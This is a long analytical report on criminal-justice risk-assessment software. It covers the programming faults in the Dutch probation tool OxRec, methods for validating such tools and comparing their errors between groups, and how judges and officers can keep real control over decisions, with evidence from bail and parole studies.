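The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. By luck, the swap cancelled out this second fault, because it gave these people the formula meant for prisoners, which was the right one.

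| Person | Correct formula | Formula the software used | Formula after repairing only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in prison | Non-prisoner | Prisoner | Non-prisoner |
| Five months in prison | Prisoner | Prisoner | Non-prisoner |
| Seven months in prison | Prisoner | Non-prisoner | Prisoner |

The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the score for general reoffending. The program used 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the calculated risk too low for everyone with a drug problem. The difference is small but, as Ruben's case showed, it can change the category of someone near a cut-off.

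All three faults had been in the software since the service introduced it in 2018. According to the Dutch justice ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and kept using OxRec until February 2026. The ministry mentions "some adjustments" without listing them, so it is unclear whether the service also corrected the six-month rule at that time. If it didn't, short-term prisoners had been getting the right formula before the repair and got the wrong one after it.

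### Where the 21% comes from

To estimate the effect, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million. For each combination they calculated the risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation software did it. Then they checked whether the two results fell in the same category.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
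|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Software's category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Software's category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error when the percentage was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when it was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, about 21% of the categories were wrong, and about two thirds of those were too low. For violent reoffending, about 6% were wrong. The faults caused fewer errors there because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners are more alike.

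The 21% is a share of possible combinations, and nobody knows the share among real people. A complete list of combinations contains as many women as men, and as many people with a severe mental illness as without one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software gave the wrong category to 35% of people with such an illness and 7% of the rest. The error rate would be 21% in the list, where half have the illness, but about 8% among people on probation if only 5% of them had it. The true rate could also be higher than 21% if the worst-affected combinations are common in practice.

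Besides the three programming faults, the comparison includes the effect of the two questions missing from the Dutch version, on immigrant status and severe mental illness. This is why the inspectors concluded that OxRec had *never* given a correct result. Everyone received an average value for immigrant status, so everyone's percentage was slightly off, although many of the errors round to zero. This standard is harsh, because the "correct" score takes account of immigrant status, which the service had left out to avoid discrimination. The inspectors respond that the service should have re-estimated all the weights without that question.

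The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), instead puts the share of recommendations with a wrongly assessed risk at "approximately a quarter". That figure isn't in the full report and is most likely 21% rounded up. The word "recommendations" is more misleading than the rounding, because the inspectors simulated scores and did not look at the advice officers wrote. When an MP asked about the "quarter" figure, the state secretary for justice replied with the 21% and the 6%, in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Van Bruggen, 2026). Those two figures are the better ones to cite, with an explanation that they come from a simulation.

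### What the faults did to people

The inspectors did not examine whether wrong scores changed officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. They found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, and the Netherlands publishes only some of its judgments. A mention shows only that the score reached the judge. A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary, quoted in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, said that judges weigh all the circumstances and that probation advice is only one of them. Ministry officials, however, told the state secretary in an internal note, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that the advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

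One MP asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the faults, but received no number. Another asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received a heavier punishment than they should have, and the answer in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) was no. This answer offers little reassurance because nobody has looked for such cases.

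The government says nobody can find out afterwards whether the faults led to different advice, because the human judgement behind the advice can't be reconstructed. This is true for any one person, but the service could still learn a good deal. If it has kept the answers officers entered, it can run them through a corrected program and count how many real people were in the wrong category. The count would leave out the effect of severe mental illness, which officers couldn't enter. The service could then compare officers' final ratings before and after the autumn repair. If people with the same answers received higher final ratings once their scores went up, the scores were influencing the advice. The comparison would not be perfect, because officers may have begun to distrust OxRec at about the same time.

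### Old data and unfamiliar definitions

OxRec would have had problems even if it had been programmed correctly. Dutch officers also apply its old Swedish weights to suspects who have not been convicted. The service adopted the tool after its developers tested it on Dutch data from 2011 and 2012, and nobody has tested it since.

The definitions also differ between the Swedish data and Dutch practice for eleven of the thirteen questions. In the Swedish data, someone counted as having a job if they did paid work for at least four hours a month. Dutch officers also count voluntary work and looking after children, so a parent at home gets the weight that the researchers calculated for paid employees. The developers thought these differences might partly explain why the score ranked Dutch people less accurately than Swedish ones.

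The inspectors found no programming faults in the three sexual-offence tools, but nobody knows how well the tools work in the Netherlands. Researchers have tested STATIC-99R there, but not STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007. They tested it on people from 1995 to 2002 and did not check whether the tool's risk categories match how often people reoffend. The software also does not combine the tools' results, so officers have to do this themselves and may make mistakes.

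### Privacy, neighbourhood and income

The service had carried out a privacy assessment of its advice process, but it didn't mention algorithms, the part of the process most likely to need assessing. Only one of the three organisations told people in its privacy statement that it might use their data to estimate risk.

When Gijs van Dijck warned of ethnic profiling in 2020, the minister replied that OxRec selects on socio-economic status, not origin. That doesn't answer his objection that the two are connected. The Dutch human-rights institute accepts variables like neighbourhood and income only if the organisation shows that they make the tool substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists. The organisation must also monitor quality continuously, and the benefits must outweigh the harm. In five years, the service had not compared OxRec with and without neighbourhood and income.

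In parliament, the MP Ingrid Coenradie raised the opposite concern, asking whether ignoring proven risk factors would make the estimates less realistic. The state secretary agreed that this was a danger. She also agreed that a statistical difference between groups is not automatically discrimination, but insisted that a service must justify using it. The service will remove a variable only if it finds the distinction unjustified.

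Dropping neighbourhood would have little effect on accuracy. The service reports a change of 0 to 2 percentage points on average, which fits the developers' finding that this factor contributes very little. Nobody has measured the effect of dropping income.

### What officers learned about their own judgement

Official policy was that OxRec supports the officer's judgement and doesn't replace it. The training podcast gave a different impression. It compared officers' own judgement to tossing a coin and told them not to dismiss the score. It also said that an officer who thought someone's risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was only one or two points from the medium range, and adjust her judgement accordingly. In the simulation, the percentages for general reoffending were typically off by about five points, so a gap of one or two points was too small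 to rely on.

The software also made it easy to go along with the score. It automatically put the percentage and category into the report, then immediately prompted the officer for a final rating. It didn't show which answers had raised the risk most, although the formula is public. Some of the five officers said that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, saved them thinking, or could decide the rating when they were unsure. Others said they still had to give full reasons and could depart from the score.

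An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, which the inspectors cite, found that OxRec and criminal history influenced officers' final ratings most. OxRec had the most influence on the violence rating, but the researchers did not consider it decisive for the general rating. Together with the podcast, these results make it hard to accept the service's description of the score as only a "mirror".

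### Nobody in charge, and a slow pause

The inspectors attributed much of this to how the tools were managed. No person or committee was responsible for them, and knowledge about them was scattered across three organisations. Advice on maintenance was given case by case, and the directors of all three organisations had to approve it. The service had too few software tests to catch the faults, no schedule for validation and no standard way of checking for discrimination.

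The Inspectorate told the boards about its first findings in July 2025. It thought it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible or, failing that, to suspend the use of OxRec. But it had not studied what stopping would involve, and it noted the service's warning that stopping would have "very adverse operational consequences". The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At 43,500 uses a year, officers would have run it about 25,000 times between July and the pause, including some after the swap was repaired.

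An MP asked why the pause had not come sooner. Van Bruggen answered that the service could not responsibly have paused earlier, because the change affected many employees and it needed time to make new working arrangements. Jessica Westerik of Reclassering Nederland, speaking for the three organisations in ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*, called the findings confronting and valuable.

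During the pause, officers estimate the risk with the structured questionnaire they already used, which covers nine subjects such as housing, money and addiction. A colleague can check the result. The service plans to bring OxRec back after it has verified the whole program. It has ordered a privacy assessment, is investigating the disputed variables, and is preparing rules for evaluating each tool. The ministry promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. Neither the ministry nor the service appears to have announced a restart.

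The three sexual-offence tools remain in use because the ministry saw no need to pause them. The service has stopped the tool that its developers had tested on Dutch people and kept two that nobody is known to have tested in the Netherlands. This is understandable as a response to programming faults, but it doesn't address the more basic question of whether those tools predict correctly.

### Checking the program against known answers

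A service can avoid the worst of this with an inexpensive test. Someone who didn't write the program uses the published formula to work out results for a few dozen invented people, by hand or in a spreadsheet, and compares those results with the program's output. The service treats any difference beyond rounding as a fault until someone explains it.

A tester whose only invented case was a man with no drug problem who had spent five months in prison would have missed all three faults in OxRec, because two of them cancelled out and the third didn't apply to him. A better approach is to start with one ordinary case and change one answer at a time, so that each weight shows up as the difference between two results. The tester should also add cases on both sides of every boundary, such as five and seven months in prison, and run each case through every formula.

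Other tools need different kinds of known answers for testing. A release-date calculator needs dates that experts have worked out from real orders. Record linkage can use pairs of records confirmed by fingerprints, and a note-taker needs recordings with transcripts and notes that people have checked. With a language model, the tester should run each case several times and consider the worst result as well as the average.

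### A validation study on local people

A program can follow its formula perfectly and still predict badly, so the next step is a validation study, which tests statistically whether the tool predicts correctly for the people the service uses it on. For a two-year reoffending score, the researchers do the following.

1. Select everyone assessed in a period that ended at least two years ago, including suspects and people who were never in prison if officers use the score on them.
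2. Calculate the score from the answers officers recorded at the time, with the definitions they used.
3. Find out from court records who reoffended, and take account of time spent in custody, when a person had less opportunity to do so.
4. Measure how well the score ranks people, and compare the predicted percentages with what happened.

For the last step, suppose 400 people have a predicted risk of about 20%. The researchers would expect 80 to reoffend, though chance could produce anything from about 64 to 96. If only 50 do, the predicted risk is too high, and the service should not put it in reports until someone has corrected it. The researchers should repeat this check separately for prisoners and non-prisoners, because opposite errors in the two groups can cancel out in the average, as might have happened with the swapped formulas.

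Dutch probation has good material for such a study. Its officers have filled in OxRec since 2018, and the inspectors point out that the service could have used those records to re-estimate the weights. WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, measures reoffending every two years. Its latest round covers 2012 to 2022 and includes adults who have finished probation supervision, according to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026). The service would first have to settle whether it can legally and practically link those data to its own assessments.

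The results need interpretation. If officers send high-risk people to treatment and the treatment works, fewer of them will reoffend than the score predicted, and a useful tool will look inaccurate. Convictions can also come long after the offence, so a study in 2026 mostly describes people whom officers assessed in 2023 or earlier, though that is still far more recent than the evidence from Sweden in 2009.

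### Comparing errors between groups

The same study should count false alarms and missed cases separately by sex, age and origin. If officers don't record origin, a statistics office could link it to the results without showing the service anyone's personal data.

A tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. In this invented example, a tool rates 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, half of the people it rates high-risk and a tenth of those it rates low-risk reoffend.

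| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| People rated high | 250 | 750 |
| False alarms among those who don't reoffend | 125 of 800 (16%) | 375 of 600 (63%) |
| Missed cases among those who do | 75 of 200 (38%) | 25 of 400 (6%) |

A "high" rating means the same thing in both groups, so the supplier can claim that the tool is fair. But among people who will never reoffend, those from group B are four times as likely as those from group A to get a high rating. Better programming can't entirely remove this conflict, because the tool can't be equal on all these measures at once as long as the recorded reoffending rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

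A service therefore has to decide which difference matters before it sees the results, based on how it will use the score. When a high rating can lead to someone being refused release, false alarms matter most. When a high rating leads to a place on a treatment programme, the missed cases in group A are the bigger problem, because those people don't get the help. If police watch group B more closely, the claim that "high" means the same in both groups may also be false.

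The researchers should also re-estimate the formula without the disputed variables and compare the two versions. If the version without income predicts almost as well, the service should use it. If it predicts much worse, the service has evidence for the argument it needs to make to the human-rights institute.

### A pilot, and records that allow a second look

Officers should then try the tool in a pilot where its output doesn't affect anyone. Two officers independently answer the questions for the same 50 files. If they often disagree about whether someone misuses drugs, the percentage depends on who fills in the form, and the service should clarify the instructions before changing the formula. During the pilot, the service should also check whether staff understand the output, for example by asking them what "high" means, how many people in that category reoffend, and for whom the score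 is less reliable.

Once the tool is in use, the service should keep a record of each result with the version of the program, the answers entered, the officer's estimate before she saw the score, her final rating and her reasons for any difference. The Dutch inspectors could date the faults to 2018 only because the history of the program still existed. With a record of officers' earlier estimates, the ministry could also have seen how often officers changed their minds after a wrong score, which it now says nobody can reconstruct.

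These records contain sensitive information, so the service has to restrict access and set a date for deleting them. That date should be late enough that the next validation study can still use them.

Staff should rerun the known cases after every change to the tool, including repairs. In the table of formulas, for example, correcting only the swap would have created a new error for people with short prison terms. Staff should also rerun the cases after changes outside the program, such as a new definition of a job, a different cut-off, a new sentencing law or the use of the score on a new group. If the tool uses a language model, the supplier may replace the model without the service changing anything. The contract should require notice of this, and staff should rerun the tests every few months in case the notice doesn't come.

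### An owner, a stopping rule and a fallback

None of these tests will happen regularly unless they are somebody's job. The service should name one person who owns the tool, with a budget for testing and the authority to switch the tool off without needing approval from several boards. The owner should not work for the supplier, and ideally someone other than the owner carries out the tests. The owner should also answer outside criticism in writing, with evidence. If someone at the Dutch probation service had been required to do so in 2020, the service might have measured the effect of neighbourhood and income within a year.

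The owner and the decision-makers who receive the results should agree on a stopping rule before the tool goes live. It could be as simple as this:

| What the owner finds | What the service does |
|---|---|
| A known case gives the wrong answer | Stops using the tool that day for everyone the fault could affect |
| Predicted percentages differ from results by more than chance | Stops reporting percentages and categories until someone has corrected them |
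| One group has clearly more of the errors the service decided to watch | Stops using the tool for restrictive decisions while it investigates |
| A law or definition changes | Stops using the affected part until it passes the tests again |
| A validation study is overdue | Stops using the tool after a fixed date |

The last line may seem severe, but without it a study is easy to postpone every year.

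A service can follow a stopping rule only if it can work without the tool. Dutch probation knew of serious faults in July, warned that stopping would be very disruptive, and needed until February to arrange an alternative. The alternative relied mostly on things the service already had, such as trained officers, a questionnaire and colleagues to read each other's work, and it spent those months agreeing how to use them. A service can do this in advance by writing the instructions, telling courts and prosecutors what a report without a score will look like, and working out how many extra hours a second reader needs. It can then have one office work without the tool for a week each year to check whether the plan is realistic and whether officers can still make the assessment themselves.

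The fallback of having officers work without a score also needs testing, since they may make more mistakes than officers with a good score. The Dutch pause offers an unusual chance to do this. If officers keep recording the facts that OxRec uses, researchers can later calculate corrected scores for the same people and check both those scores and the officers' unaided ratings against who reoffended. The first full two-year results would be available from 2028 and would show whether the officers' ratings predicted reoffending better than chance.

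## Keeping the decision with the officer, judge or board

Even when a tool passes every test, whether it ends up making the decisions depends on the people who use it. The EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard its output. Most officials can already do so formally, but they may not be able to in practice when they are busy, and their signature on a decision doesn't show whether they could.

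### What a decision-maker needs in order to disagree

A human decision is real if the decision-maker could have decided otherwise. She therefore needs the authority to depart from the AI tool's output, enough time, access to the file, an understanding of the tool's limits, and confidence that disagreeing won't count against her. Any of these can be missing even when the authorised person has signed the required form.

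Suppose Ruben's probation officer needs her manager's approval to depart from his risk score. The report is due on Wednesday and the manager is away until Thursday, so she leaves the score as it is, even though nobody ordered her to follow it and the report carries her name.

A judge who signs 40 leave orders in a four-hour session has six minutes for each, enough to read a summary and a score, and perhaps to notice that they contradict each other, but not to open the reports behind them. Even a judge with more time needs the file. If Marc's judge receives only a rating of "high" and a one-line conclusion, the judge can reject the rating but has no basis for a different view.

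An official who doesn't know how a tool works has a similar problem. Catalan prisons had used the risk tool RisCanvi in more than 89,000 cases by 2021, yet the law professor Miquel Julià-Pijoan complains in infoLibre that the weight of each factor is unknown. An official who thinks a prisoner's new family ties make him safer than his rating indicates can't tell how much the rating already reflects them, so she may count them twice or not at all.

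The penalty an officer faces for disagreeing with the tool is rarely written down. If she lowers a rating and the man then attacks someone, an inquiry will name her, but if she leaves a wrong "high" in place, a harmless man stays in prison and nobody finds out. MHS, which sells the LS/CMI, a widely used North American assessment, acknowledges in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* that overrides can come under scrutiny after violent events. A service can't promise that there will be no inquiry, but it can put in writing that an inquiry will judge a reasoned override on what the officer knew at the time, and will question her just as closely if she followed the tool.

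Managers can check most of this by asking who last departed from the tool's output, how long it took, and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody can name a case, the power to depart from the output probably doesn't exist in practice, even if it is in the manual.

Even an official with all these advantages may accept wrong output because of automation bias. She may follow a result that the file contradicts, or overlook a problem because the tool gave no warning. Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish academic, argues in *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement* that this bias and a defensive culture in the civil service have led professionals to disregard their own judgement. He writes about RisCanvi and VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for domestic violence cases. His qualitative approach can explain how this happens but not how often.

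### A judge with and without the recommendation

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first hearings after an arrest. At each, a judge decided whether to release the person without payment or require them to deposit money with the court first (cash bail). Four of the six researchers, including Kosuke Imai, had already published an analysis of nearly the same data in 2023.

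The tool in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history. It scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers ran the assessment in every case but showed the results to the judge in a random half. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

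| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release without it | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

On balance, seeing the tool's recommendation moved about one decision in eighteen towards it. Some people got cash bail who otherwise wouldn't have, but about as many avoided it, so the number given cash bail hardly changed.

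The first row shows why agreement alone doesn't measure influence. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw them, and in 69.9% of cases where the judge did not. A manager who knew only the first figure could overestimate the tool's influence. Experts can also confuse the two figures. In their review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in the 2024 paper that is the figure for cases where the judge did not see them.

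The researchers found no significant change in the judge's mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Court records can't show what people held on cash bail would have done if released without it, but because cases were split at random, the researchers could still compare the number of mistakes with and without the tool. Suppose that in each half of the trial 700 people would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 560 of them with the tool and 550 without it, the tool has led to ten fewer needless bail orders. The researchers can calculate that difference without knowing the 700. They also found no clear sign that the judge rejected the tool's advice in the right cases.

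Following the tool every time would have been worse. It recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and the researchers estimate that always following it would have led to more needless bail orders. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now old, and a newer model might do better or worse.

These interim results cover about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, but other research is consistent with them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over the years. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending where services used risk tools, but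 more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The reviewers conclude that judges show little sign of relying too much on such tools. This is a problem both for critics who assume that people always copy the machine and for suppliers, because a tool that hardly changes decisions can't improve them much.

### When advice helps and when it gets in the way

Most tools show their output in every case. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested whether showing it only sometimes would be better. They recruited 1,096 people online to estimate how likely each of 50 real American defendants was to break the terms of their release before trial. Some participants got no advice. Others made their own estimate, then always saw an algorithm's and could change theirs. A third group saw the algorithm's estimate only when a second program, trained on earlier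 participants' mistakes, predicted that it would be closer to the truth than their own, which happened in 37% of cases.

| Advice | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Always, after the person's own estimate | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| Only when the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |

Selective advice led to a slightly better score than constant advice. People accepted selective advice 74% of the time, compared with 31% for advice shown in every case. They may have learned to ignore constant advice.

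Selective advice scored better and greatly reduced false alarms, but it also increased misses, failing to flag about half of the people who went on to break their terms. That trade-off might be acceptable for decisions on weekend leave but not for a ban on approaching a former partner. A service would have to decide which kind of mistake matters more before switching such a system on.

Noti and Chen also re-examined data from an earlier experiment in which people always made their own estimate first. In 36% of cases that first estimate was better than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, or roughly one estimate in nine overall, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the final answer worse. Writing down a first view is the only way to tell that this has happened, though it doesn't prevent it.

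The trial in Wisconsin supports showing advice sparingly. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that, if the aim is to predict new crimes, the judge should see the recommendation only when the person has relatively high scores and a warning for violence. The gain was small for such a complicated rule, at about ten fewer wrong decisions per 1,000.

### An experiment with parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested the idea that officials will decide more fairly if they can see how biased the tool is. They recruited 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or refuse parole to invented candidates based on real American criminal histories. Each person decided eight cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers used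 no real AI. They made up the recommendations so that exactly half were wrong, and used random numbers for the charts.

Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. With the plain recommendations, they agreed with the AI in 59% of cases. The advice was no better than a coin toss, so people who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50% of cases. We would expect 59% agreement if participants copied the advice in nearly one case in five and ignored it in the rest. Adding the chart lowered agreement to 57%, but that difference could easily be chance.

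The researchers' main claim is that the charts made people fairer. They measured how much each person's accuracy differed between black and white candidates, regardless of which group was judged more accurately. The average gap fell from 27 percentage points when people decided alone to 17 with advice and 11 with the charts.

However, a gap like this shrinks automatically as people make more decisions. Someone who judges four black and four white candidates can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 points. Unbiased participants who were each right 60% of the time would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points after 8, 16 and 32 decisions. The measured gaps are no larger than these. This suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions could explain the whole result, although the researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they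 would not matter. This is not enough evidence for a service to buy bias charts, particularly since participants also found the version with charts harder to use.

### How far this carries over to sentences

None of these experiments involved an official deciding on leave, release or recall. Unlike a bail judge, a probation officer often works for the organisation that chose the tool, and she may write her report alone on a form that displays the score just before the field for her own rating. She could well rely on the score more than the judge in Wisconsin did. But she may also have known the person for a year, while the judge was meeting a stranger, and that could lead her to rely on it less.

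Online participants are even further from real decisions, because they can't meet the person, have no file and will never face an inquiry. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) came closer by using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants predicted whether people who had left prison would return for a new crime within two years. According to a 2022 preprint with the same title, they included professionals who work with the tool, and algorithmic support consistently made predictions more accurate. That counts in favour of such tools, but a prediction in a study is easier to improve than a decision in which the officer must also consider treatment, victims and her own position.

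The design of the Wisconsin trial is more useful elsewhere than its results. A similar trial could show how much of the 78% agreement between Dutch officers and OxRec comes from officers seeing the score. If the Dutch service brings OxRec back, it could show officers the score in a random half of cases for the first year. Officers are already working without it, so nobody would lose anything they have now. After a few months the service would know how much the score changes officers' advice, and two years later it would know whether those changes are improvements.

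### Why the number of overrides proves little

The override rate isn't enough to show human control, though services often offer it as evidence. In an invented example, software reads the notes on 1,000 missed appointments and sorts the absences by whether there was a good reason. Officers confirm or change each result. Later someone investigates every case thoroughly and finds that the software was wrong in 100.

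The officers overrode the software 30 times. In 20 of those cases they corrected an error, so 80 of the software's 100 errors remained. In the other ten the software had been right, and the officers introduced an error. That left 90 errors in total, ten fewer than without their review.

The same software could produce very different results with other teams.

| Team | Overrides | Right | Software errors that passed through | Errors added | Errors left |
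|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The officers above | 30 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Same rate, poorer judgement | 30 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Frequent overrides | 150 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

Two teams have an override rate of 3%, but one improves on the software's results and the other worsens them. The team with the most overrides looks undisciplined, and 60 of its changes are wrong, but it leaves the fewest errors. A low rate can mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking its output, and a high rate can mean that officers are careful or that they distrust the tool whatever it shows. The rate is still worth recording, because zero overrides in thousands of cases is a reason to investigate.

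The totals also don't reflect how serious each error was. If the ten added errors excused people who had no good reason, and the 20 corrections spared people a recall, the checking achieved much more than the net reduction of ten errors shows.

Staff can change RisCanvi's ratings but mostly don't, according to AlgorithmWatch. The Catalan prison service doesn't appear to have published its own count of how often they do. Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose firm Eticas audited the tool, told Euronews in 2024 that there was no measurement and no inside data on how people handle its suggestions. Frontline staff interviewed for the audit were also confused about how the final risk is determined, which would make it hard for them to know when to disagree.

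An override can also fail after the officer has made it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) mentions reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, and prosecutors then cited the original score to oppose parole. A service that counts overrides would count these cases as human control. To prevent such use of the original score, every report that shows it should give the final rating first, with the reasons for the change and the original score right beside it.

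### Louisiana, where the board cannot override the score

A Louisiana law that took effect on 1 August 2024 bars the parole committee from releasing a prisoner unless an approved risk assessment rates him as low risk, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 11 (SB 5)* (2024). He must also have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence and completed the required programmes, and every member of the panel must vote for his release.

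The law makes the rating a condition for granting parole, not for holding a hearing, but in practice the rating keeps people out of the process. WWNO (2025), a New Orleans radio station, reported that only prisoners rated low risk qualify. Seven national experts told its reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population.

The wording of the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) indicates that the low-risk condition was previously one of several conditions for parole by majority vote. A prisoner who didn't meet them could still get parole if the whole panel agreed. Now a prisoner with a bad score can't get parole even if the whole panel agrees.

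Developers built the state's tool, TIGER, about a decade ago to support rehabilitation. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that the score doesn't reflect prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves and is based on facts they can't change. As his hearing approached, Calvin Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, but none of this could improve his score.

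The committee can refuse to release a man whom the tool rates as low risk, but it can't release one whom the tool rates higher. It can therefore correct a rating that is too low but not one that is too high.

Parole has since fallen sharply. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) compares the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714 and releases on parole from 858 to 185. At the committee's old rate of granting parole, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. So fewer hearings account for roughly three quarters of the fall in releases, and a stricter committee accounts for the rest.

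The missing hearings cannot all be attributed to the score, because the disciplinary requirement also became stricter and the law was not in force for the first seven months of Landry's term. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, also says that earlier reforms had made more prisoners eligible and that this pool had since run out. The state could settle the question by publishing how many prisoners met every condition except the low-risk rating.

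The rule still applied in January 2026, according to Verite News. In May 2026, Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara wrote in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the governor had largely handed the parole board's power to an algorithm. The rule covers a shrinking group, because Louisiana has abolished parole for nearly everyone whose crime took place on or after 1 August 2024 (Axios, *Louisiana eliminates parole and reduces "good time" early release*, 2024).

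The argument for a fixed rule is that it treats people with the same score alike, and that elected politicians answer for it instead of an unknown officer. Legislators often set fixed limits, such as the share of a sentence that someone must serve. But a prisoner can serve out a minimum term, whereas he cannot change a score that depends on his past. Such a law should at least let the committee hear the case of someone whose circumstances the score leaves out.

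### A routine for deciding

A service that wants a human to make the decision has to arrange the work so that the official forms a view before the tool can influence it. The routine below is for important decisions, such as refusing leave, recalling someone or granting release. The times are rough assumptions, and each service should replace them with its own.

| Step | Time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
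| 1. Read the file without the tool's output | 60 minutes | Gives up much of the time a summary would save |
| 2. Record a provisional view and the main reasons | 5 minutes | The official may become attached to it |
| 3. Look at the output | 1 minute | The software has to hide it until now |
| 4. Check the inputs against the file | 10 minutes | The tool has to display them |
| 5. Hear the person | 30 minutes | Delay, and sometimes an interpreter |
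| 6. Decide | 5 minutes | The official can no longer leave it to the tool |
| 7. Write reasons that stand without the score | 15 minutes | Gives the person more to challenge |

Suppose Marc, a prisoner, asks for weekend leave. The judge reads his file and writes "grant: address confirmed, returned on time from two earlier leaves" before opening the risk score, which is high. The score's inputs include an escape in 2019, but the file shows that Marc was in hospital that day and the prison recorded him as absent. The judge asks him about it, has the entry corrected and grants the leave. If the judge had seen the score first, they might have put Marc's two earlier returns down to luck.

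The correction could have gone the other way. If the escape had been real and the judge had overlooked it, the score would have been a good reason to check again. The score is therefore useful even though the reasons for the decision have to stand without it. An official can use a gap between the score and her provisional view to see where to look again. She can then cite what she finds there as a reason for the decision, but not the score alone.

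A simple test for step 7 is to cross out every sentence that mentions the tool and read what is left. Nothing is left of "Refused because of a high risk of not returning". "Refused because he came back two days late in March, gave no explanation and has no confirmed address" remains, and Marc can also see from it what to change before he asks again.

The whole routine takes a little over two hours. For the judge with 40 leave orders, that would mean 84 hours of work instead of four, so no court will do it every time. The counsellor can take on the first four steps and put the score on a separate last page of her report, for the judge to read last. A shorter check is enough for a favourable decision that nobody disputes and that the judge can easily reverse. If a service can't find the two hours even for recalls and refusals of release, its officials can't properly review the tool's output,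 and it should stop using the tool for those decisions.

### When overrides bring back human bias

The more freedom officials have, the more their prejudices can affect decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on when judges departed from the advice of Virginia's sentencing tool. Age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient departures. Being black was linked to longer sentences, which suggests that the judges' own bias was involved.

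Judges can also be inconsistent without being prejudiced. In another study that the reviewers describe, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they treated high-risk defendants too leniently when the charge was minor and low-risk defendants too harshly when it was serious.

This is a better reason to monitor overrides than to forbid them. A study of 62 American judges found that some did better than the algorithm they overrode. The better judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how someone will behave. A ban on overrides would have prevented the good ones as well as the bad.

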